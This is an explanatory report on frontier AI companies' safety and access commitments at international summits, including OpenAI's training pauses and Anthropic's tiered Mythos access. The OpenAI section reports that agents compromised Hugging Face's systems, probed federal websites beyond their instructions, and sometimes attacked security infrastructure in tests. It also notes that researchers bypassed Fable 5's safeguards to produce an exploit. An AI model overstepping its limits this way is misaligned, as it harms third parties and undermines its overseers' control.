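# Frontier AI companies on global access and safety at international summits

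## What AI companies promised at the Seoul and New Delhi summits

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. These companies tell governments that the technology poses a severe risk of large-scale harm, such as by helping people build weapons of mass destruction or by escaping human control, and that every country should have it. They have made both claims at the AI summits, which governments hosted at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026).

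Frontier safety and global access compete for space on the agenda of these summits. Frontier safety means keeping severe risks from AI within bounds, whoever builds the model. Global access means the use of AI tools, models and computing power by people and governments in countries that do not build frontier AI. The most basic form of access is a chatbot subscription. Capacity-building goes further and gives a country the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and shape AI. Some governments want sovereign AI, which is capacity that they control to some degree, for example through data centres on their own soil. Export controls, the limits that governments put on selling advanced chips abroad, restrict how far countries can pursue any of these.

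Safety and access can support each other, but summits last only a few days and each host sets the priorities. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, Singh describes how the summits' focus changed. Bletchley dealt with existential risk. Seoul added a network of safety institutes and voluntary company commitments, and Paris added public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. By New Delhi, the focus was on economic development and AI diffusion, the spread of AI use through a population.

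### The Seoul commitments

Governments and companies signed separate documents in Seoul. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Also on 21 May, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the sixteen are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. The other three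 are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations joined later, and the British government's page for the document, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, the only commitment with a deadline. A safety framework is a company's set of rules for measuring severe risks and acting on them. The text then sets out three outcomes in eight paragraphs.

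Five of the eight paragraphs cover the first outcome, managing risk. Companies promise to assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training (paragraph I). They will set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk is unacceptable unless they reduce it (II). They will explain how they will find and apply mitigations, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft (III). They will write down in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold (IV), and they will keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments (V). For the second outcome, accountability, they will assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources (VI). For the third, transparency, they will report publicly on how they carry out the first six paragraphs, unless publication would increase risk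 or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit (VII). They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging the risks and the framework (VIII).

The most important promise is in Paragraph IV, where signatories commit to develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can keep the risk below those thresholds, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.

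That promise is strong, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own model has crossed them. A threshold may be based on the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or another relevant factor. The company has to explain how it chose the threshold, give examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to tell whether a breach has occurred. Companies do not have to choose the same level, so one with a lax threshold can easily keep its promise. A company may also change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons.

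Only some governments have a defined role. Companies should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their "home governments" as appropriate, and should share with those governments details that they withhold from the public. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so the first sixteen signatories have six home governments between them. Kenya or Indonesia could use an American model in its schools and still have no defined role in deciding how much risk from that model is tolerable. Such a country could be included only under the looser wording of paragraph VIII, as one of the "external actors" that a company may or may not involve.

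The commitments contain very little else on global access. The closest item is the last in a list of good practices, where the companies affirm that they will develop and deploy frontier AI to help address "the world's greatest challenges". The commitments do not mention prices, languages or computing power for poorer countries.

The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database, followed on 22 May as a second company document. In it, technology companies affirm the importance of safety, innovation and inclusivity, three values taken from the Seoul Declaration. But the pledge opens with what companies "acknowledge" and "affirm", whereas the safety commitments list particular things companies "will" do, one of them by a particular date.

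### Whether the companies kept the promise

There was reason from the start to doubt these promises. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. OpenAI's record later improved. Its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published just before the Paris summit, reports that the American and British institutes had evaluated the company's o1-preview and o1 models.

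The Paris deadline required little new work from OpenAI, which had published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, five months before Seoul. The best evidence for the wider group is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It found capability thresholds in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Eight of these nine companies are among the sixteen first signatories, so half of the original group had such thresholds.

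The other half did not necessarily break the promise, because the Seoul text allows other kinds of thresholds. METR noted that Cohere's framework emphasises risks in particular domains over purely catastrophic ones, and that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the rest. This variety is to be expected when every signatory writes its own rules, and it makes having a framework a weak measure of compliance.

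A better measure is whether a framework can stop a company from developing or deploying a model, and OpenAI has changed its rules on this. In February 2025, the company scored each model's risk after mitigation. It could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. The revised *Preparedness Framework* uses capability thresholds instead. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

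Both versions are conditional in the same way as paragraph IV. The earlier version set a fixed limit that outsiders could cite, at least on paper, while the revised version depends entirely on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

### OpenAI's pauses as a test

OpenAI applied the rule in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

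In a separate incident, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test had already caused alarm by compromising the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold.

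The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI supported the decision with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but roughly one in twelve forbidden requests in the first test still got past Astra's own refusals, leaving the remaining layers of protection to catch them.

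A second halt came in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reported that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. The company told reporters it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access, and says the pause ended on 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

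During this pause, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

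OpenAI largely kept the Seoul promise on the ordinary part of paragraph IV. When it found that a model had reached a threshold, it slowed down, added safeguards, and continued only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. The delays were expensive, and OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company would hardly have accepted that expense, or dropped a planned release, if it did not take its framework seriously.

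Sceptics can fairly answer that the same company raised the alarm and declared it over, in Astra's case within 25 days. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework while applying it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported that most of the framework dates back to 2023. The Seoul text permits such changes if the company explains them, and OpenAI did. Still, an outsider in September 2026 could not have said exactly which requirement GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet. No signatory has publicly said that it has reached the extreme case, in which no mitigation works and the company gives the model up. The same Axios report said that neither company was stopping, and gave Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

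OpenAI has moved towards a stricter rule. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For companies under those rules, part of what they volunteered in Seoul is becoming a legal obligation.

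### Paris, New Delhi and the turn to access

By the time the safety frameworks fell due, the summits' focus had shifted away from safety. In Paris, about sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The United States and Britain refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government objected that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity.

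India made access to AI the main topic of its summit. Initially, 88 countries and international organisations backed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, and late additions brought the total to 91. One of the declaration's seven pillars is to democratise access to AI resources. The United States had its own version of that aim. A speaker for the American side, quoted in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), called complete technological self-containment unrealistic for any country and offered American help with "strategic autonomy". By then, OpenAI was making a similar offer to governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme.

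The companies made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. All five American companies had also signed commitments in Seoul.

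Companies made two voluntary commitments in New Delhi, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Under the first, companies use aggregated data to help governments understand how people use AI. This is meant to improve policy, including on jobs, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Microsoft's adoption figures are an existing example of such data. Under the second, companies strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations, which test how well a model works in different languages and cultural settings. Vaishnaw called the package "a shared commitment for inclusive and shared AI", according to Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments unveiled at India AI Impact Summit*.

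| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Real-world use of AI; performance across languages and cultures |
| Duty | Publish a safety framework, set thresholds, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot stay below them | Share aggregated usage data; strengthen evaluations |
| Deadline | Framework due by the Paris summit | None reported at the launch |
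| Means of checking | The company's own assessment, public reporting, fuller disclosure to home governments | None reported at the launch |

The New Delhi pledges offer governments in the Global South (the developing and emerging countries) information about who uses the companies' AI systems, for what, and how badly the systems perform in local languages. They are not quite access pledges, since no company undertook to lower a price, build a data centre or train anyone. Fortune classed them as safety pledges, which stretches the term. The information is valuable and could also serve safety, since a safeguard tested mainly in English may fail in Tamil. But a company could honour both New Delhi commitments in full without ever delaying a model, whereas honouring the Seoul commitments could require a delay.

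In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, put standardised monitoring first among its takeaways from the New Delhi summit.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain, which hosted the first summit and refused to sign at the third, now wants a new agreement on safety. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The day before, the leaders of Britain's safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had written to warn him that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). The Compact would have four guardrails. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention,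 incident reporting and independent safety checks, and the prime minister's office adds beneficial use.

The independent checks would be the main change from Seoul, where each company judges its own models. OpenAI, at least, seems open to common rules. On the day of Burnham's announcement, it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a starting point for shared safety standards and accepts limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Two months earlier, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it had called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, led by the United States.

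American leadership looks like the least likely part. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported after Burnham's September speech at the United Nations that President Trump rejects the push for global AI rules. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, adds China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable to the obstacles. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham's government has also chosen to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so if the talks stall, Britain could have neither an agreement nor a law. Most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration have no seat of their own in the G20, so they would again depend on other governments to decide how safe their imported AI has to be.

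## Anthropic's case for putting security first

Amodei set out his complaint about Paris in a short statement that Anthropic published in February 2025. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. Possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, AI will be comparable to a new country full of highly intelligent people, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".
2. Summits should therefore concentrate on keeping democracies in the lead, on the security risks of AI, and on the economic disruption that it will bring.
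3. The Paris summit gave these issues too little focus and urgency.
4. Paris was therefore a missed opportunity, and the next summit should put all three at the top of its agenda.

To help keep democracies in the lead, Amodei wanted governments to pay much more attention to the AI supply chain, including chips and the equipment that makes them, so that authoritarian countries could not use AI to establish military dominance. This is the closest his statement comes to a position on export controls. The security risks he had in mind were non-state groups using AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI systems acting on goals that nobody intended. He also asked governments to monitor AI's effects on work and eventually to ensure that everyone shares in its economic benefits.

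Amodei was pleased that companies had published safety plans under the Seoul commitments, but he wanted governments to enforce the transparency of those plans and help outside evaluators measure the dangers. That goes further than the Seoul text but is still a modest request, since companies would keep choosing their own thresholds.

He discussed sharing only the economic benefits and did not mention capacity-building. A country could receive a generous share of the gains and still depend entirely on foreign companies.

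### Whether the forecast came true

The forecast looks much better in late 2026 than many people would have guessed in early 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before their release in November. They also took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it in a form that a computer can check.

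Whether this amounts to a country of geniuses depends on how literally one takes the phrase. *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a longer version that Amodei published in January 2026, in which he imagined the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners and millions of copies of a model working at superhuman speed by about 2027. He also wrote that such AI could arrive in as little as one to two years. That makes his earliest date between early 2027 and early 2028, slightly later than in the Paris statement. In June 2026, Anthropic rated its Mythos 5 model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a few people could still outperform it in its strongest area.

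Anthropic's case holds even if Amodei's predictions do not come true literally, as long as AI becomes dangerous enough within a few summits to deserve the top of the agenda. In September 2026, OpenAI found that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which is dangerous enough. A government that had dismissed Amodei's dates as hype would have been badly prepared for that danger.

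### Whether security should come first

Even if the forecast is right, security might not deserve first place. In *The Paris AI Summit*, written for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the Paris declaration's move away from "AI safety" rhetoric focused on existential threats. They preferred its attention to sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and especially the future of work. They argued that making AI help workers requires strong labour protections and action against monopolies, and that safety should not be the overarching frame for regulation.

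They also called Paris a missed opportunity, but their reason was that the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation. Müller and Spielkamp made a similar complaint in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They wanted the summit to challenge the belief that bigger models are better and the power this belief gives a few companies.

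The best reply to the Oxford authors is that severe risks have become practical problems for the people they want to protect. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. An attacker with a similar model could use such flaws to shut down a hospital or a payment system, and work on sustainability or inclusivity would do little to help its users. Amodei also listed economic disruption among his concerns, so he and his Oxford critics agree that the future of work belongs on the agenda. His charge that Paris neglected his issues is therefore weakest on the economy.

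This reply does not deal with the concentration of power. Amodei worried about what authoritarian states might do with AI, but in his statement he did not discuss what it would mean for a handful of companies, or one democratic government, to decide who gets it. Tasioulas and colleagues ended with that concern, and events in the summer of 2026 were a good example of it.

### Keeping democracies ahead while others have access

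In principle, democracies can keep a lead over China in AI while other countries use the democracies' systems. Anthropic's list of supported countries is consistent with this, since it includes India and many African countries, such as Kenya and Ghana, but not China. It also includes Chad, Equatorial Guinea and Kazakhstan, which few people would call democracies, so Anthropic does not limit ordinary access to democracies.

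The conflict is greater for a country that wants to train its own models, because it needs large numbers of advanced chips, which tight control of the supply chain would make harder to get. Amodei did not specify which countries count as democracies, or how a country that is neither a close ally nor a rival would be treated. The US government, rather than democracies as a group, also licenses exports of American models.

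### Amodei in New Delhi

A year after Paris, Amodei repeated his forecast at the New Delhi summit but spoke much more favourably about access. AI Spectrum India reported him as saying that the world was now "increasingly close" to the country of geniuses. He spoke of treating diseases and reducing poverty across the Global South, and warned about autonomous behaviour by models, misuse by individuals or governments, and economic displacement. The report does not include a call like the one he made in Paris for control of the chip supply chain. According to Business Today (2026), he said India would play a "central role" in both the opportunities and the risks.

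Anthropic had just opened an office in Bengaluru, its second in Asia after Tokyo, and announced a partnership with the Indian technology company Infosys. It was also working with three Indian education and development organisations, EkStep Foundation, Pratham and Central Square Foundation, to use Claude in education, agriculture, healthcare and digital infrastructure. It planned to prove these uses in India and then extend them to other developing countries. Anthropic would also work with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project to test Claude in Indian languages on tasks such as legal work and advising farmers.

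Most of this is access to Claude rather than capacity-building. The language tests come closest to capacity-building, because local organisations help decide what a good answer looks like.

The New Delhi summit does not seem to have improved Amodei's opinion of summits. In a June 2026 interview transcribed in The Wire's *'Narendra Modi Suddenly Telling Everyone to Hold Hands'*, he called the event "extremely disorganised" and said summits with heads of state generally are.

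### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic tries to combine safety with access in how it releases its strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the cybersecurity safeguards worked in an earlier version. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check requests and answers for signs of a harmful task. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past the limit still doesn't reach the really dangerous material. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers it instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5%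 of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

A school or small business abroad can use nearly all of the model's abilities, while Anthropic withholds those an attacker would most want. Legitimate defenders want those abilities too, so the application process is very important.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, in force since October:

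| Tier | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals doing defensive security work | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that attack systems with permission, to test them | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

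These criteria concern an applicant's work and security controls, not its nationality. In principle, a bank in Nairobi could apply for Defense Access on the same terms as one in New York, and Anthropic considers that tier enough for most operators of critical infrastructure. But a foreign electric utility that wants top-tier access to test its own grid needs a review involving the American government.

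### Who received Mythos, and who had to wait

Anthropic had been far more selective in the spring. *Anthropic opens Mythos*, from heise online, reported that the company's first partners were mostly American, though the British AI Security Institute also got early access. Other governments quickly saw the problem with giving only a few organisations a tool that finds flaws in everyone's software, when their own banks and power companies were not among them.

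India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, warned that the cyber challenge from Mythos "is going to be a big one". The Mainstream's *India explores access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI amid security and policy concerns* reports that her government opened talks with Washington and Anthropic, and that officials insisted access must be "equitable". Officials also wanted Anthropic to host Claude inside India, arguing that banks, telecoms and critical infrastructure could not depend on systems hosted abroad, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*.

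The European Union's talks with Anthropic stalled after four or five meetings, and European Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case, The Next Web reported. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, because the invitation came at short notice. It also reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its own new model.

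On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* named fourteen of them, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India, but none in Africa or Latin America.

Anthropic has a strong defence of this selection. It chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When such an organisation fixes a flaw, users in Lagos benefit as much as users in London. Anthropic also expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so speed mattered more than covering countries evenly. The defence is weaker for software that only one country uses. If nobody there has access, a flaw in its tax system or national payment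 network will still be there when an attacker with a comparable model looks for it.

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code that exploited a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every other model it tried could produce the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

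The restrictions excluded even close allies of the United States. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview while ENISA had no access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 went first to a set of approved American organisations. ENISA waited about three months for Mythos 5. By then there was a newer version, 5.1, which neither ENISA nor, reportedly, the British institute had received, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

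Gupta (2026) reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that by early July India's IT ministry was building its own capability to test critical software instead of waiting for Mythos. This is a form of capacity-building, though not the kind people had celebrated in New Delhi.

Although Anthropic objected to the order, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated the company's view that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is fair, transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts. This view is broadly consistent with the Paris statement. However, Amodei had not addressed in Paris the possibility that a democratic government might use its control over AI against other democracies.

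### Whether the position is good for business

A sceptic can find a commercial motive in this. In his Paris speech, Vance suggested that calls for strict rules may serve to entrench large companies, and Tasioulas and colleagues noted that such calls often come from companies that would gain from less competition. They did not name Anthropic, but the description fits it. By its own account, Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, so rules built around such frameworks would cost it less than they would cost a newcomer.

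The foreign expansion is also good business. Amodei said in New Delhi that coding use of Anthropic's models in India had doubled in recent months, The Core reported. The wider release of Mythos in June came a day after Anthropic filed for a stock market listing that could value it at more than $1 trillion. Scarcity can also be excellent publicity, and it helped bring Commission officials to San Francisco.

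Anthropic answers that its caution costs it money. Many users complain that Fable's safeguards block too much. The company also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse, which it acknowledged "carries real costs for us with customers". Stronger evidence came on 12 June, when Anthropic had just lost its newest products to a government order and still used its public reply to argue that governments should be able to block unsafe models. A company that wanted regulation only as a barrier to its rivals would have had every reason to leave that argument out.

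The costs are good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about safety, but weaker evidence that other countries can rely on the company. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, a large allocation of computing power for testing, and advance copies of its reports on threats. It made no comparable promises there to India, the EU or any other foreign government, though it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination.

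## OpenAI's case for access through partnerships with governments

Anthropic made its firmest promises of access to Washington. OpenAI has a programme for making them to other governments. Under OpenAI for Countries, launched on 7 May 2025, the company negotiates a separate partnership with each country. OpenAI (2025) described five parts:

1. OpenAI helps to build data centres in the partner country, which should give the country more control over its data.
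2. Citizens get a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, for uses such as healthcare, education and public services.
3. OpenAI keeps improving the security and safety controls on its models, including the physical security of the data centres.
4. OpenAI and local investors pay into a national start-up fund.
5. The partner country invests in Stargate, the data centre project that OpenAI had announced in January 2025 with Oracle and SoftBank.

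Under the fifth part, a country that wants a data centre at home also helps to pay for American ones. OpenAI first aimed for ten projects with individual countries or regions, and by January 2026 it counted eleven partner countries.

### Why OpenAI regards access as a safeguard

OpenAI assumes that countries will build on somebody's AI, and that those that do not choose American systems may choose those of an authoritarian state that uses AI to consolidate power. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the world would "have to choose between democratic AI and autocratic [AI]", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*. If he is right, each country that chooses American AI makes the world slightly safer.

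OpenAI gives three examples of what makes AI democratic: people are free to choose how they use and direct it, governments cannot use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also argued in New Delhi that spreading AI widely is "the only fair and safe path forward" because the alternative is to concentrate power. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) also quotes his forecast that early versions of true superintelligence may be only a couple of years away. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he called for urgent regulation and suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

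Altman's argument is the better of the two. If superintelligence is that close, leaving it to one or two countries would be dangerous even if they were democracies. Lehane's argument depends on there being only two options, and many governments believe they have more. The think tank report *America's AI Exports Program*, from IFP, says countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong incentives to hedge between Washington and Beijing.

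The US government, OpenAI's closest partner, also opposes the kind of international body Altman proposed. White House officials rejected treaty-based global governance of AI and promoted "AI sovereignty" instead, according to ISAS's *India and the United States Pax Silica and the AI Partnership*. By this they meant that partners combine American technology with their own data, languages and leading companies. This closely resembles OpenAI for Countries.

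### The capability overhang

George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now runs the programme, makes an economic case. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), he warned that a few countries could pull so far ahead that others would struggle to catch up. A capability overhang is the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. The evidence comes from OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), published the same month.

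OpenAI measured this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. Harder questions usually need more of them. To compare like with like, the company looked only at subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. It found that:

- A power user (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user.
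- Across more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading countries used three times as many per person as the lagging ones.
- Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries.
- Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

The last finding is the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that access alone is not enough, because these people already had tools that their employers were paying for. The country comparison is much weaker evidence. As OpenAI acknowledges, the $20 price of ChatGPT Plus is a larger share of income in a poor country, so subscribers there may be unusually intensive users. Pakistan's high average covers only people who pay for ChatGPT Plus, probably a small and unusual group. Microsoft's measure, the share of working-age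 people who use generative AI at all, is closer to what a government would want to know.

Reasoning tokens also measure input, so someone who gets a good answer with few tokens scores lower than someone who gets a bad answer with many. OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, stands to gain if the problem is that people use it too lightly, because the obvious remedy is to use it more.

The eleven partners were Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. These were not the countries most at risk of falling behind. OpenAI put their combined population at more than 350 million and their combined GDP at about $15.4 trillion, which is roughly $44,000 a person. None is in Africa or South Asia. A separate education programme includes other countries, such as Jordan, Kazakhstan, and Trinidad and Tobago.

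### What the security paper allows OpenAI to withhold

Ten days after the launch, OpenAI published a short paper on security. It begins with the company's mission to benefit all of humanity and then gives three principles for pursuing that mission abroad. The first is to "extend and maintain our technology leadership". The second, the only one that involves other countries, is to build an international coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". The third is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

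In the same paper, OpenAI commits to working with the US authorities that oversee export controls. It also requires anyone, including a partner's own engineers, to get its direct approval before accessing its models, information systems or intellectual property.

OpenAI's most important condition is that it will assess the risk of each new model before deploying it, because some advanced models may present risks under its Preparedness Framework that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments".

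A country might pay for a data centre expecting the newest model to run there, but OpenAI could decide that the model is safe to run in Texas and not in that building, perhaps because thieves or insiders could more easily steal the weights. Citizens might still reach the model over the internet, but a ministry or hospital that wanted a local data centre because its records cannot leave the country would have to use an older model. The paper does not list the unsuitable environments, and it includes no commitment to notify the partner or give it a say in the decision.

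The problem is likely to grow, because the framework requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. OpenAI has already held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A partner government also depends on the US government, which in June 2026 cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models.

The condition is right on safety grounds. OpenAI could not promise every partner the newest model on the day of release and also keep its Seoul commitment to withhold a model whose risks it cannot reduce enough. But the condition undermines the word "sovereign", which OpenAI uses freely in its announcements. A country whose supplier can refuse it the next model has a local service that can be very useful, but only limited sovereignty.

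### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates became the first partner in May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised a 1-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts running in 2026. In return, the Emirates would invest in Stargate's American sites. It would also become the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide. The cluster belongs to a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presented as part of an agreement between the two governments.

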